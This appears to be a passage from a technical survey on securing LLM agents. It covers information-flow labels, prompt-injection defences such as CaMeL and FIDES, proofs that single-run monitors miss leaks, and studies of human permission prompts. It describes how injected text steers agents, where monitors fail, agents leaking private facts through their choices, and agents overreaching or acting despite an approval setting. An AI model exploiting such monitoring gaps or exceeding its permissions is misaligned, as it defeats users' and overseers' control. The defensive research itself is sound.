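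Labels spread further when messages had to pass through other agents. With five working agents and four secret calls per task, sending everything through a central agent raised the share of calls at risk of refusal by about five percentage points over an ideal layout with direct connections. Labels spread less when there were more agents, and also when only a few agents had the secret tools. But if every agent can contact every other, a team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections to monitor, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Labels still spread in the ideal layout, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need a safe way to lower them. They didn't measure how many of the at-risk calls a real policy would block.

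A monitor can also try to work out which inputs influenced an output. Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds the messages that influenced a model's response and regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only those messages' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input.

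### Keeping outside text away from the planning model

CaMeL and FIDES limit the spread by hiding data from the planning model. Both split the work between this model and a second one that reads outside text, a pattern the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planning model refers to the hidden data by variable name.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Before any tool runs, one model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls a second model when it needs to extract facts from outside text. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows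 or denies the call.

A program written in advance has to handle results its author has not seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL agents could do reasonably well on their benchmarks.

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, checks each tool result as it arrives. If the data has a higher label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planning model calls the email tool, has a second model summarise the hidden result, and passes the hidden summary to Slack. The decision to send the message is still trusted, because the planning model never received the emails' text.

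Some tasks cannot work this way, because the next step depends on what an email says. The planning model may then open the variable, but the conversation takes on the variable's label. FIDES checks two main rules. An action with consequences, such as a payment, needs a trusted decision and trusted arguments. Data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
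| When the agent chooses its steps | All at once, before reading outside text | One at a time |
| What outside text can do | Select among branches already in the program | Influence the planning model once it opens a variable, after which the monitor restricts its calls |
| Formal guarantee | None comparable to the one for FIDES | No forbidden copying of labelled data |

Both systems assume that the planning model, the tools and the labels are trustworthy. CaMeL's protection also depends on the program being narrow. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched off on a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose which tool ran.

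### Attacks stopped and work lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with an agent that has one label for the whole conversation and hides nothing. The table gives utility without an attack, in percent, and the number of successful attacks in separate runs. The attack counts exclude cases the researchers found AgentDojo had scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Email, calendar and files | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
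|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| One label for the conversation, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, checks off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The single label stopped every attack but severely limited the agent's work on Slack, where one untrusted message blocked most of what followed. FIDES also stopped every attack and completed more than twice as many of the Slack tasks. It did worse than the single label on travel, where the policy allowed many tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding that text, as FIDES does, only made the task harder. Average utility across the four kinds of account was 84% with no checks, 42% with the single label and 50% with FIDES.

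Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, reduced the loss. FIDES's average lead over the single label grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, and its utility on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. A better model helps less on tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text, which make up about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

The zero in the last column may not hold in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a real operator has no list of the fields attackers will use. If the operator wrongly marked a field as trusted, an attacker could exploit it.

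For CaMeL, Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with the policies on and off. Some runs with attacks did not finish, so the totals differ.

| CaMeL on banking tasks | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without an attack, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Utility without an attack, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks, policies off | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
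| Successful attacks, policies on | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

On these figures, the policies cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. They prevented very few attacks because planning in advance had already defeated most of them. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needed a call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The policies matter more against attacks that need no calls outside the plan, such as the false data in Choi and colleagues' tests, which only the strict version of CaMeL stopped completely. The loss of utility also occurs outside banking. Garby and colleagues cite a test in which CaMeL with policies completed 7 of the 21 Slack tasks.

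Planning in advance also lowers utility. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with no policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. Utility fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons are unfair to labels. An undefended agent in a serious application would normally ask for approval before every consequential action, yet benchmarks let it act freely. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without any approval. Using the model o3-mini, an agent without labels could finish 24.3% of tasks this way, and FIDES could finish 50.1%. Their successor to FIDES, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It gives the planning model the labels and policies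 that apply, so the model can avoid opening variables it doesn't need. The objection is sound where the agent would otherwise need constant approval, but it doesn't apply where the operator would have let the agent act alone.

### Releasing chosen facts

An agent often has good reason to use data in a way its label forbids. The user may want a secret figure sent to a customer, or a payment made to the account number in an untrusted invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two kinds of controlled exception. Declassification permits the release of chosen secret data, and endorsement lets chosen untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. It is hard to choose what to release without giving an attacker control over the choice.

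FIDES can decide whether the planning model may see a piece of data based on how much information it can carry. Suppose an agent should create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. A second model reads the email and may answer only yes or no. The planning model can see this answer because one bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer but cannot use it to name a different tool. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed it.

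A policy can also consider who made the decision. If the user asks the agent to send a tax file to an accountant, no outside text influenced that choice, so the policy can treat the disclosure as intentional even if the accountant is not on the file's list of readers. The same disclosure would be suspect if the agent had decided on it after reading a stranger's email.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data as trusted. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs an action with consequences. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls, but any instruction hidden in the email then becomes trusted too. Prudentia has no similar option for secret data, because its designers think disclosure decisions depend too much on the situation for a general release.

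Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, writes its endorsements into its program before it reads any outside text. For a request to pay a bill described in a file, the program can state that the file's contents may determine the payment. On the banking tasks, Randori's utility with GPT-5.2 was 75%, twice that of CaMeL with policies, although Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies. Removing endorsement lowered utility by 12.5 and 10.4 percentage points with the two other models. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

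*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, which uses a content checker when the policy does not specify whether a recipient is trusted. The checker receives the outgoing message and every private record that might have influenced it, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as copied text. It can release a harmless message that the label alone would block, but the decision then depends on the checker's judgement.

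### Releases that fit one argument

Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) makes endorsement much narrower. Suppose a coding agent reads an untrusted log to find which file made a test fail. The agent needs the file's name from the log, but the log should not affect which tool the agent uses or whether a change is approved.

In CXI, ordinary code checks that the name refers to a permitted file in the project. It then issues a typed release, which lets the name fill only one argument of one action. If the log contains the word "approved", the agent may quote it in a comment but cannot use it to fill the approval field. The quotation remains untrusted, so a second agent that reads the comment gains no authority from it.

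Approval for a code change covers only that exact change. The permission for each call also works only once, so an attacker cannot make the agent repeat an authorised action.

CXI rejected all 20 attack cases and none of the 6 harmless ones. A version that checked only the origin of each argument rejected 12 of the attacks. Santos-Grueiro wrote these cases to isolate particular failures, so they don't show how common the failures are.

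The tests with live agents give a better idea of how much useful work is lost. Of the 169 episodes in which the coding agent did not safely complete its task, 73 failed because the monitor could not interpret the agent's output, 61 because the proposed change was not authorised, and 35 because the authorised change did not complete the task. On AgentDojo, CXI authorised 204 actions, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised ones. He reports 199 safe completions in 720 episodes, but that total covers six set-ups, so it does not measure CXI's own utility.

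CXI also requires writing many rules. The policies for 24 kinds of action covered 149 arguments and had 141 tests. A first audit still found 18 problems, such as releases that were valid in too many places and code that the policy treated as harmless text.

### Influence through the agent's choices

Checking labels does not show whether a permitted message is correct. An email can still make the second model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. As in data-only attacks on programs, the policy permits every step.

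Labels can also miss secrets that affect what an agent does without appearing in what it sends. Suppose an agent has stored two public leaflets, one on diabetes and one on heart disease. It reads a patient's private letter, then forwards the matching leaflet to an outsider. The leaflet is public, so it passes the label check, but the choice of leaflet reveals what was in the letter.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, changing the secret data does not change the effects an outsider can see. The guarantee does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of sequence. The researchers considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after a call that may read secrets, as the stored bit does.

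CaMeL can track some of these choices. If its program sends an email only when a bank balance exceeds a certain sum, the interpreter treats the email as dependent on the balance and blocks it. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in this tracking. The interpreter raises a variable's label when a step changes the variable, but not when a secret causes the program to skip that step, so the unchanged value can reveal the secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

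*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warned that Python makes strong guarantees about information flow difficult, and recommended a language designed for security. Garby and colleagues later built one, called LLMbda, with a computer-checked proof that secret data cannot change the probability of any public result, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers secret data that influences which steps the program takes, as well as data that is copied directly. They had to design Randori around the resulting restrictions. For example, an error message from a failed attempt can carry untrusted data into the next one, so Randori first runs its attempts on simulated tools whose responses can be trusted.

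A monitor that tracks choices still faces a trade-off between missed leaks and false alarms. Pandey and colleagues note that such a monitor rejects nearly every disclosure after a private read, harmless or not. They also prove that no monitor limited to single runs can catch every such leak without false alarms.

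## Violations visible only across several runs

Pandey and colleagues use a scheduling assistant to analyse leaks through an agent's choices, like the choice of leaflet that reveals what is in a patient's letter. The user asks the assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week. The assistant is allowed to share when the user is busy, but not why.

Suppose slots 10 and 11 are free and the user has one appointment at another time. The assistant offers slot 10 if the appointment is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. Both offers are accurate and within the user's permission, but a colleague who knows this habit can infer the interview from an offer of slot 11. *MNC* (2026) points out, for a similar scheduling task, that removing words such as "medical" or "legal" from messages does not prevent such leaks, because the pattern of times may still reveal the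 reason.

### A condition on pairs of runs

Pandey and colleagues express the user's permission as a condition on two runs. If both runs have the same request and the same permitted view of the private data, they must disclose the same thing. In symbols, for any two runs *t* and *t*′ of the assistant,

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
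|---|---|---|
| low(*t*) | The request and other non-sensitive inputs | Find a time for a team meeting |
| hi(*t*) | The private data the agent can read | The full calendar |
| *D* | The view of that data that the purpose permits | Whether each slot is free or busy |
| obs(*t*) | What the agent discloses | The message to colleagues |
| α | The parts of a disclosure that matter to the policy | The slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient |

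The two runs in the example have the same request and the same free and busy slots, but the assistant offers different times, so the pair violates the condition.

Noninterference, an older and stricter rule, has no *D* and forbids private data from having any effect on what an outsider observes. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers this too strong for a useful agent, because a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests is supposed to reveal when its user is free. But permitting exceptions means someone has to write them for each task. Pandey and colleagues accept that choosing *D* and α for a realistic workflow can take substantial human judgement, and a poor choice changes which disclosures count as violations.

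### Properties of sets of runs

A rule such as "no outside send after a private read" can be checked on each run separately, and a system obeys it if every run passes. The scheduling condition can't be checked this way, because whether an offer of slot 11 is acceptable depends on what the assistant offers in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider named such conditions hyperproperties in *Hyperproperties* (2009).

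An ordinary property *P* is a set of runs. If *T* is the set of all runs a system can produce, the system satisfies *P* when *T* ⊆ *P*. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of sets of runs, one for each permitted system, and the system satisfies it when *T* ∈ *H*. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a one-second limit on the average response time over all runs. One slow run does not prove a violation, because faster runs may keep the average within the limit.

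Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k*-safety if *k* runs are always enough to prove a violation. The safety properties that Schneider's monitors enforce have *k* = 1, and the scheduling condition has *k* = 2. For larger *k*, they describe a system that splits a secret into *k* shares. Anyone who collects every share can reconstruct the secret, so the system must never output all of them, even across different runs.

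An operator could prevent that by keeping a permanent record of the shares already released. Such a record is much less useful for the scheduling assistant, because it would need to contain another run with the same request and free slots but a different reason for the appointment, and that run may never have happened.

### Why one run is never enough

The proof considers an assistant that can produce only one run, *t*. This assistant satisfies the condition because the only pair to check is *t* with itself, and *t* discloses the same thing as itself. Flagging *t* would therefore be a false alarm for this assistant. Since *t* can be any run, a monitor that never raises false alarms cannot flag any run, so it misses every violation.

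The result holds no matter how much information the monitor has about the run or how capable the judging model is. A monitor with access to the full calendar can establish that the user has an interview and that the assistant offered slot 11, but it can't determine what the assistant would have offered if the appointment had been an ordinary meeting.

The argument depends on the assistant having a choice. If a separate rule requires it to offer the earliest free slot, the free and busy times determine the answer, and a monitor can reject slot 11 for breaking that rule. Pandey and colleagues prove more generally that monitoring single runs is sufficient if the request and permitted view determine what any run that passes all the other checks discloses.

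The condition as written would forbid the random variation common in language models' answers. An assistant that picks at random between two free slots would violate it, even though its choice reveals nothing. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues prefer a statistical version, in which the hidden reason must not change the probability of any disclosure, given the same request and permitted view. One run can't show whether an assistant meets this version either, because a safe assistant and a leaky one may both offer slot 11. Several runs provide evidence but can't settle the question with certainty, because the leaky assistant's probabilities may differ from the safe one's by an arbitrarily small amount.

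Blocking some runs can also break requirements of this kind, though it never breaks an ordinary safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If someone removes every run except those that output the secret bit, the system reveals the secret every time.

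### What existing guards can detect

Pandey and colleagues built AL-SYNTH to find the failures a given monitor would miss. It uses a logic solver instead of a language model to search for the shortest run, or pair of runs, that passes every check the monitor can make but still violates the user's permission. For the scheduling assistant, it found two three-step runs that each collect the calendar data, aggregate it and report a slot.

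The researchers defined eight kinds of failure, including actions outside the user's intent, misuse of untrusted data and disclosures that together reveal more than the user consented to. They rated six guards by the strongest kind of monitor that each published design supports.

| Guard | What its design takes into account | Kinds of failure covered, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call | The current action, which a person reviews | 0 |
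| Task Shield | The action and the user's goal | 1 |
| RTBAS | Origins of data and dependencies between them | 3 |
| CaMeL | Data flow, control flow and permitted uses of data | 5 |
| FIDES | Labels for secrecy and origin | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and the history of data | 7 |

None of the six covers the scheduling leak, but that leak needs no test because of the proof that a guard can catch it only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms. The researchers did not run any of the scored guards, so the scores are upper limits, and a bug could make a real version do worse. The zero for approving each call may be too low, though, since a person who approves an action usually knows what they asked for.

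AL-SYNTH's results also come from small models of workflows. The researchers kept them small to check the solver against an exhaustive search, and the two agreed on all 72 combinations of monitor and failure. The solver's results were therefore correct for these models, but the models may not resemble real deployments. As a partial check, Pandey and colleagues built the scheduling workflow in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. A guard that checked tools, purposes, origins and consent allowed all three steps in both runs, but comparing the runs revealed the violation.

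They also tested nine language models as judges on ten versions of the scheduling example, with three repetitions each. The table gives the number of repetitions, out of 30, in which each model blocked or flagged something.

| What the model judged | Result |
|---|---|
| The leaking pair, one step at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| A harmless pair, one step at a time | 0 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
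| An obvious violation in a single step | 30 for all nine |
| Both runs of the leaking pair together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

The first result follows almost directly from the proof, because a model that judged one step at a time had no basis for a correct objection. Kimi-K2.6 blocked harmless steps at a similar rate, so its three blocks look like general caution. In the more informative last row, most models recognised the leak once they had both runs, but Llama-4-Maverick missed it almost half the time. But the researchers had prepared the pairs to differ only in the hidden reason, and they do not report how often the models would flag harmless pairs. A monitor in use would first have to obtain a matching run.

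### A limit on total disclosure

Pandey and colleagues tested a live agent whose calendar disclosures were each permitted but could together exceed what the user had consented to. This kind of failure can be visible in a single run. They tried two guards on two open-weights models, with 60 runs for each pairing of guard and model. One guard checked each action against the user's intent. The other kept a running total and refused any action once the total exceeded the limit.

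| Guard | Qwen3-30B, runs over the limit | Gemma-4, runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Check on intent | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Running total | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

With Qwen, the difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The intent check could detect little, because no individual disclosure went beyond the purpose of the task. The running total blocked none of 120 harmless control runs. It is a stateful policy, like the stored bit in the four-tool example, and doesn't require comparing runs. The result supports counting disclosures where consent has a clear numerical limit, but it comes from one task, and only one model ever went over the limit.

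A guard of this kind has to work from the beginning of a conversation. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), the average number of protected values agents disclosed per conversation rose from 0.02 after the first turn to 0.32 after the twentieth, and 60.5% of the first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns. The count may also have to continue from one run to the next, because otherwise an agent can release a divided secret one share per run.

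### Accepting false alarms

Pandey and colleagues conclude that an operator trying to detect leaks like the scheduling assistant's can tolerate false alarms, compare runs during use or audit the agent offline. A stored bit would be too strict for the first option, because the assistant has to read the calendar before it can offer a slot.

A monitor that tolerates some errors can often do better than that. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives an upper limit on its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of leaky runs it catches and the share of safe runs it lets through:

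balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how differently safe and leaky agents behave in single runs, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose the user has an interview, and a safe assistant offers slot 11 in 20% of runs while a leaky one offers it in 80%. TV is then 0.6, and the limit on a monitor's accuracy is 80%. A monitor reaches this limit by flagging every run that offers slot 11, which catches 80% of the leaky runs and lets 80% of the safe ones through. If both assistants offer slot 11 equally often, TV is 0 and no monitor of single runs can do better than guessing.

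Over-strict rules can also give firm guarantees without comparing runs while the agent is in use. Dongol studies a monitor that, once the agent reads any outside text, permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call. He compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys outside text. A computer-checked proof shows that an injection cannot make the agent's messages reveal anything that the reference agent's wouldn't. Nobody has to write *D* for this comparison, because the task itself determines what the agent may release.

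With this guarantee, an agent can no longer send a reply after reading an email if an injection could have used the same tool. The proof assumes that the plan is fixed in advance and that each injected instruction triggers a single call. The guarantee also wouldn't rule out the scheduling assistant's habit of offering slot 11 when the user has an interview. If the reference agent does the same, the leak doesn't count as a violation, because no injection caused it.

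### Comparing runs during use

The second option is to create the missing run. A monitor could replace the interview with an ordinary meeting, run the assistant again and check whether it still offers the same slot. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) develops the general idea of combining real runs with ones the monitor constructs. Relying on real runs alone is unreliable and also takes a lot of storage and computation. According to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), a monitor has to store the runs so far and repeatedly check the growing set. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) describes ways to reduce the number of comparisons and stored runs.

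The MELON defence, from *MELON* (2025), already compares runs to catch prompt injection. *MetaPI* (2026) describes it as running each step again without the user's task but with the tool results so far. If the model proposes a similar call both times, those results probably prompted it, so MELON flags it. MELON would not catch the scheduling leak, because it removes the task and leaves the private calendar unchanged.

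Xu measured how much seeing a second run helps a monitor detect when an assistant that serves several customers gives one customer another's data. In the test cases, no single run contained a clue. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of language models as monitors, in percent, where guessing scores 50. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind current ones.

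| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5 | 50.4 (the model imagined the second run) |
| Two actual runs | 65.8 | 90.0 |

Imagining the second run did not help the monitor, and seeing the actual run helped only to a limited extent until the monitor was also told what to compare. Choosing those instructions is difficult. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested piece of information, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that information but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared the whole reply, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless cases, because models rarely word a reply the same way twice.

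Because runs vary randomly, one extra run may not be enough. Xu shows that the number of runs needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the difference in probabilities that the monitor must detect. Detecting a difference of one percentage point therefore takes about 100 times as many runs as detecting a difference of ten. The constructed runs must also be realistic. *PACE* (2026) notes that paired verification requires an adequate model of both runs, and that the code of an agent's tool may not show how the agent chooses its inputs.

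### Auditing an agent offline

An operator can make the same comparisons on invented data before giving an agent access to real calendars and accounts. The operator can repeat them many times without delaying anyone's work, but they can't stop a leak that occurs later.

Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way. They kept the free and busy times fixed, changed only the hidden reason, and found no leak in 80 runs. The leak rate under the test conditions was at most 3.7%, with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had wrongly reported a leak that persisted across repeated tests. The assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions, but its wording happened to differ, and a program that counted a particular word registered this as a leak. The result of such a comparison therefore depends heavily on α, the choice of which differences matter.

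Audits of other tasks have found many leaks. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2026) gave browser agents a private fact on one website and then a task on another. For example, an agent learned that its user belonged to a trade union, then had to register the user for an event, either through the union or without naming an organisation. The user had told it not to share personal details with any website. Across six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, agents chose the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They chose a given option in only 1.2% of the sessions where the private fact matched a different option.

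The gap may arise because the reason for an appointment gives an assistant no obvious cause to prefer one free slot, whereas union membership makes the union's registration route look helpful. Leakage in *AgentTell* also varied by type of fact. On average, knowing the fact raised the rate of matching choices by only 2.6 percentage points for the user's bank, but by at least 72.8 for personal attributes and account settings. Every task in these tests had a general option that worked equally well, so a simple rule requiring that option would have prevented the leaks without blocking any task, but real websites won't always offer one.

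Written replies can leak in the same way. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on routine arrangements with and without records of a sensitive attribute in memory. One assistant booked a hotel for a user with diabetes and asked for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. With a prompt that discouraged oversharing, three of the five models named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. But another model could still infer it from their replies in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases, after subtracting the rate for replies written without the records. These figures count a case as a leak if any of five replies let that model identify the attribute within three guesses, so a single reply would leak less often.

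### Withholding the reason

All these methods try to detect when an agent's behavior depends on private facts. An operator can instead prevent this by giving the scheduling assistant only free and busy times. The reason for an appointment then cannot affect which slot the assistant offers, and no monitor has to compare runs. Pandey and colleagues liken this to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program separately for each level of secrecy.

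Huang and colleagues likewise suggest filtering out memories that a task doesn't need. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) proposes reducing the user's data to what the context and task require, so that the protection doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. Garby and colleagues' proof about secret data also covers every agent written in their language, LLMbda.

Withholding data still requires someone to decide what the task needs, which is the same judgement as choosing *D*. It may also require an extra run if, for example, the user wants help preparing for the interview as well as scheduling the team meeting. It also prevents the agent from using the private facts to help the user. For example, an assistant given only its user's busy times cannot keep the hour before an interview clear.

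## What fine permissions ask of people

Even when a policy only withholds data, someone has to decide what the task requires, and a finer policy usually requires more of these decisions. There are three ways to make them.

| Method | Who decides, and when | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user, as each action comes up | Read and answer every request |
| Standing rule | The user, before the agent starts | Foresee the cases the rule will cover |
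| Model reviewer | A second model, as each action comes up | Trust a judgement that is hard to inspect or change |

Finer permissions require more decisions, and they make agents safer to use only if whoever makes those decisions makes them well.

### What agents offer their users

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions. They also tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They checked whether each proposal required little work from the user, had rules with a formal basis, and had enforcement that always gives the same answer. Each quality appears in more than half of the proposals, but no proposal fully achieves all three.

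The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and a model reviewer they could barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users about every action that a permission covered and did not let them approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. In Claude, a user could set a tool to "Needs approval", yet Claude created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and found that a user could prevent it only by blocking the tool. They tested the agents between May and July 2026, and such products change quickly.

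Permissions also tend to widen over time. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 production systems used prompts, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written rules. Each click on "always allow" extends what the agent may do, and they found no principled way to reduce that access later. In Claude Cowork, Michael and Roesner could not revoke a session's access to a folder from within the app. Only six of the 21 proposals they reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

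### How well people answer prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but only 61% of the plans it proposes before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. The gap alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were harmful, and a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

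Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews Claude Code's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals also show how many of the commands were both refused by testers and blocked by auto mode.

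| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have caught 943 commands. Auto mode caught 937 by itself, so the testers would have caught only six more.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have answered so many requests. But the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start, so reducing the number of prompts could at best bring their refusal rate back to about 17%.

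The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work may do better. The experiment also did not measure how often auto mode would have blocked harmless commands in those sessions. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

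Software practitioners rate their own attention more highly. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

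Some people respond by turning the prompts off, so a policy that requires approval for every action can result in no checks at all. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Prompts that do not reveal the effect

Even someone who reads every prompt may not be able to tell what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents that misused files or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). People are more likely to publish dramatic failures, so these figures do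 not show how common each cause is in everyday use.

A typical case is a command to build a program. If one of the program's components is malicious, the build can read the user's secret keys, but the permission prompt shows only the ordinary build command. A prompt to run a Python script has the same problem, because any harmful code is inside the script.

The user in this position is no better off than a monitor that checks command text, because harmless and harmful commands can produce the same prompt. The user may know things about the project that a monitor does not, but that knowledge helps only if the prompt shows how the command relates to it. The same problem arises with harmful combinations of actions. A request to email a customer looks ordinary unless the prompt also mentions the salary file the agent opened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026)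 describes an approval screen that links earlier steps to their combined effect.

A specific question can also lead to a broad permission. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex to replace a word in one file. The permission prompt showed a long shell command for that change, but one of the options was to stop asking about a general-purpose editing command, which would have allowed far more than the change shown.

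### Standing rules that return the question

Users who set rules in advance can avoid many of these prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether the rules also protect users. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

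One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided on only ten actions, because a model had already allowed the other eight. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

| | Approval of each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
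| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules led to fewer prompts but let the most overreach through. After adjustment for differences between actions, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

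The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. Rules that decided in advance blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered (67%), while participants who received a prompt refused 33%. People who choose "never" may be more cautious to begin with, so the rule itself may not explain the whole difference.

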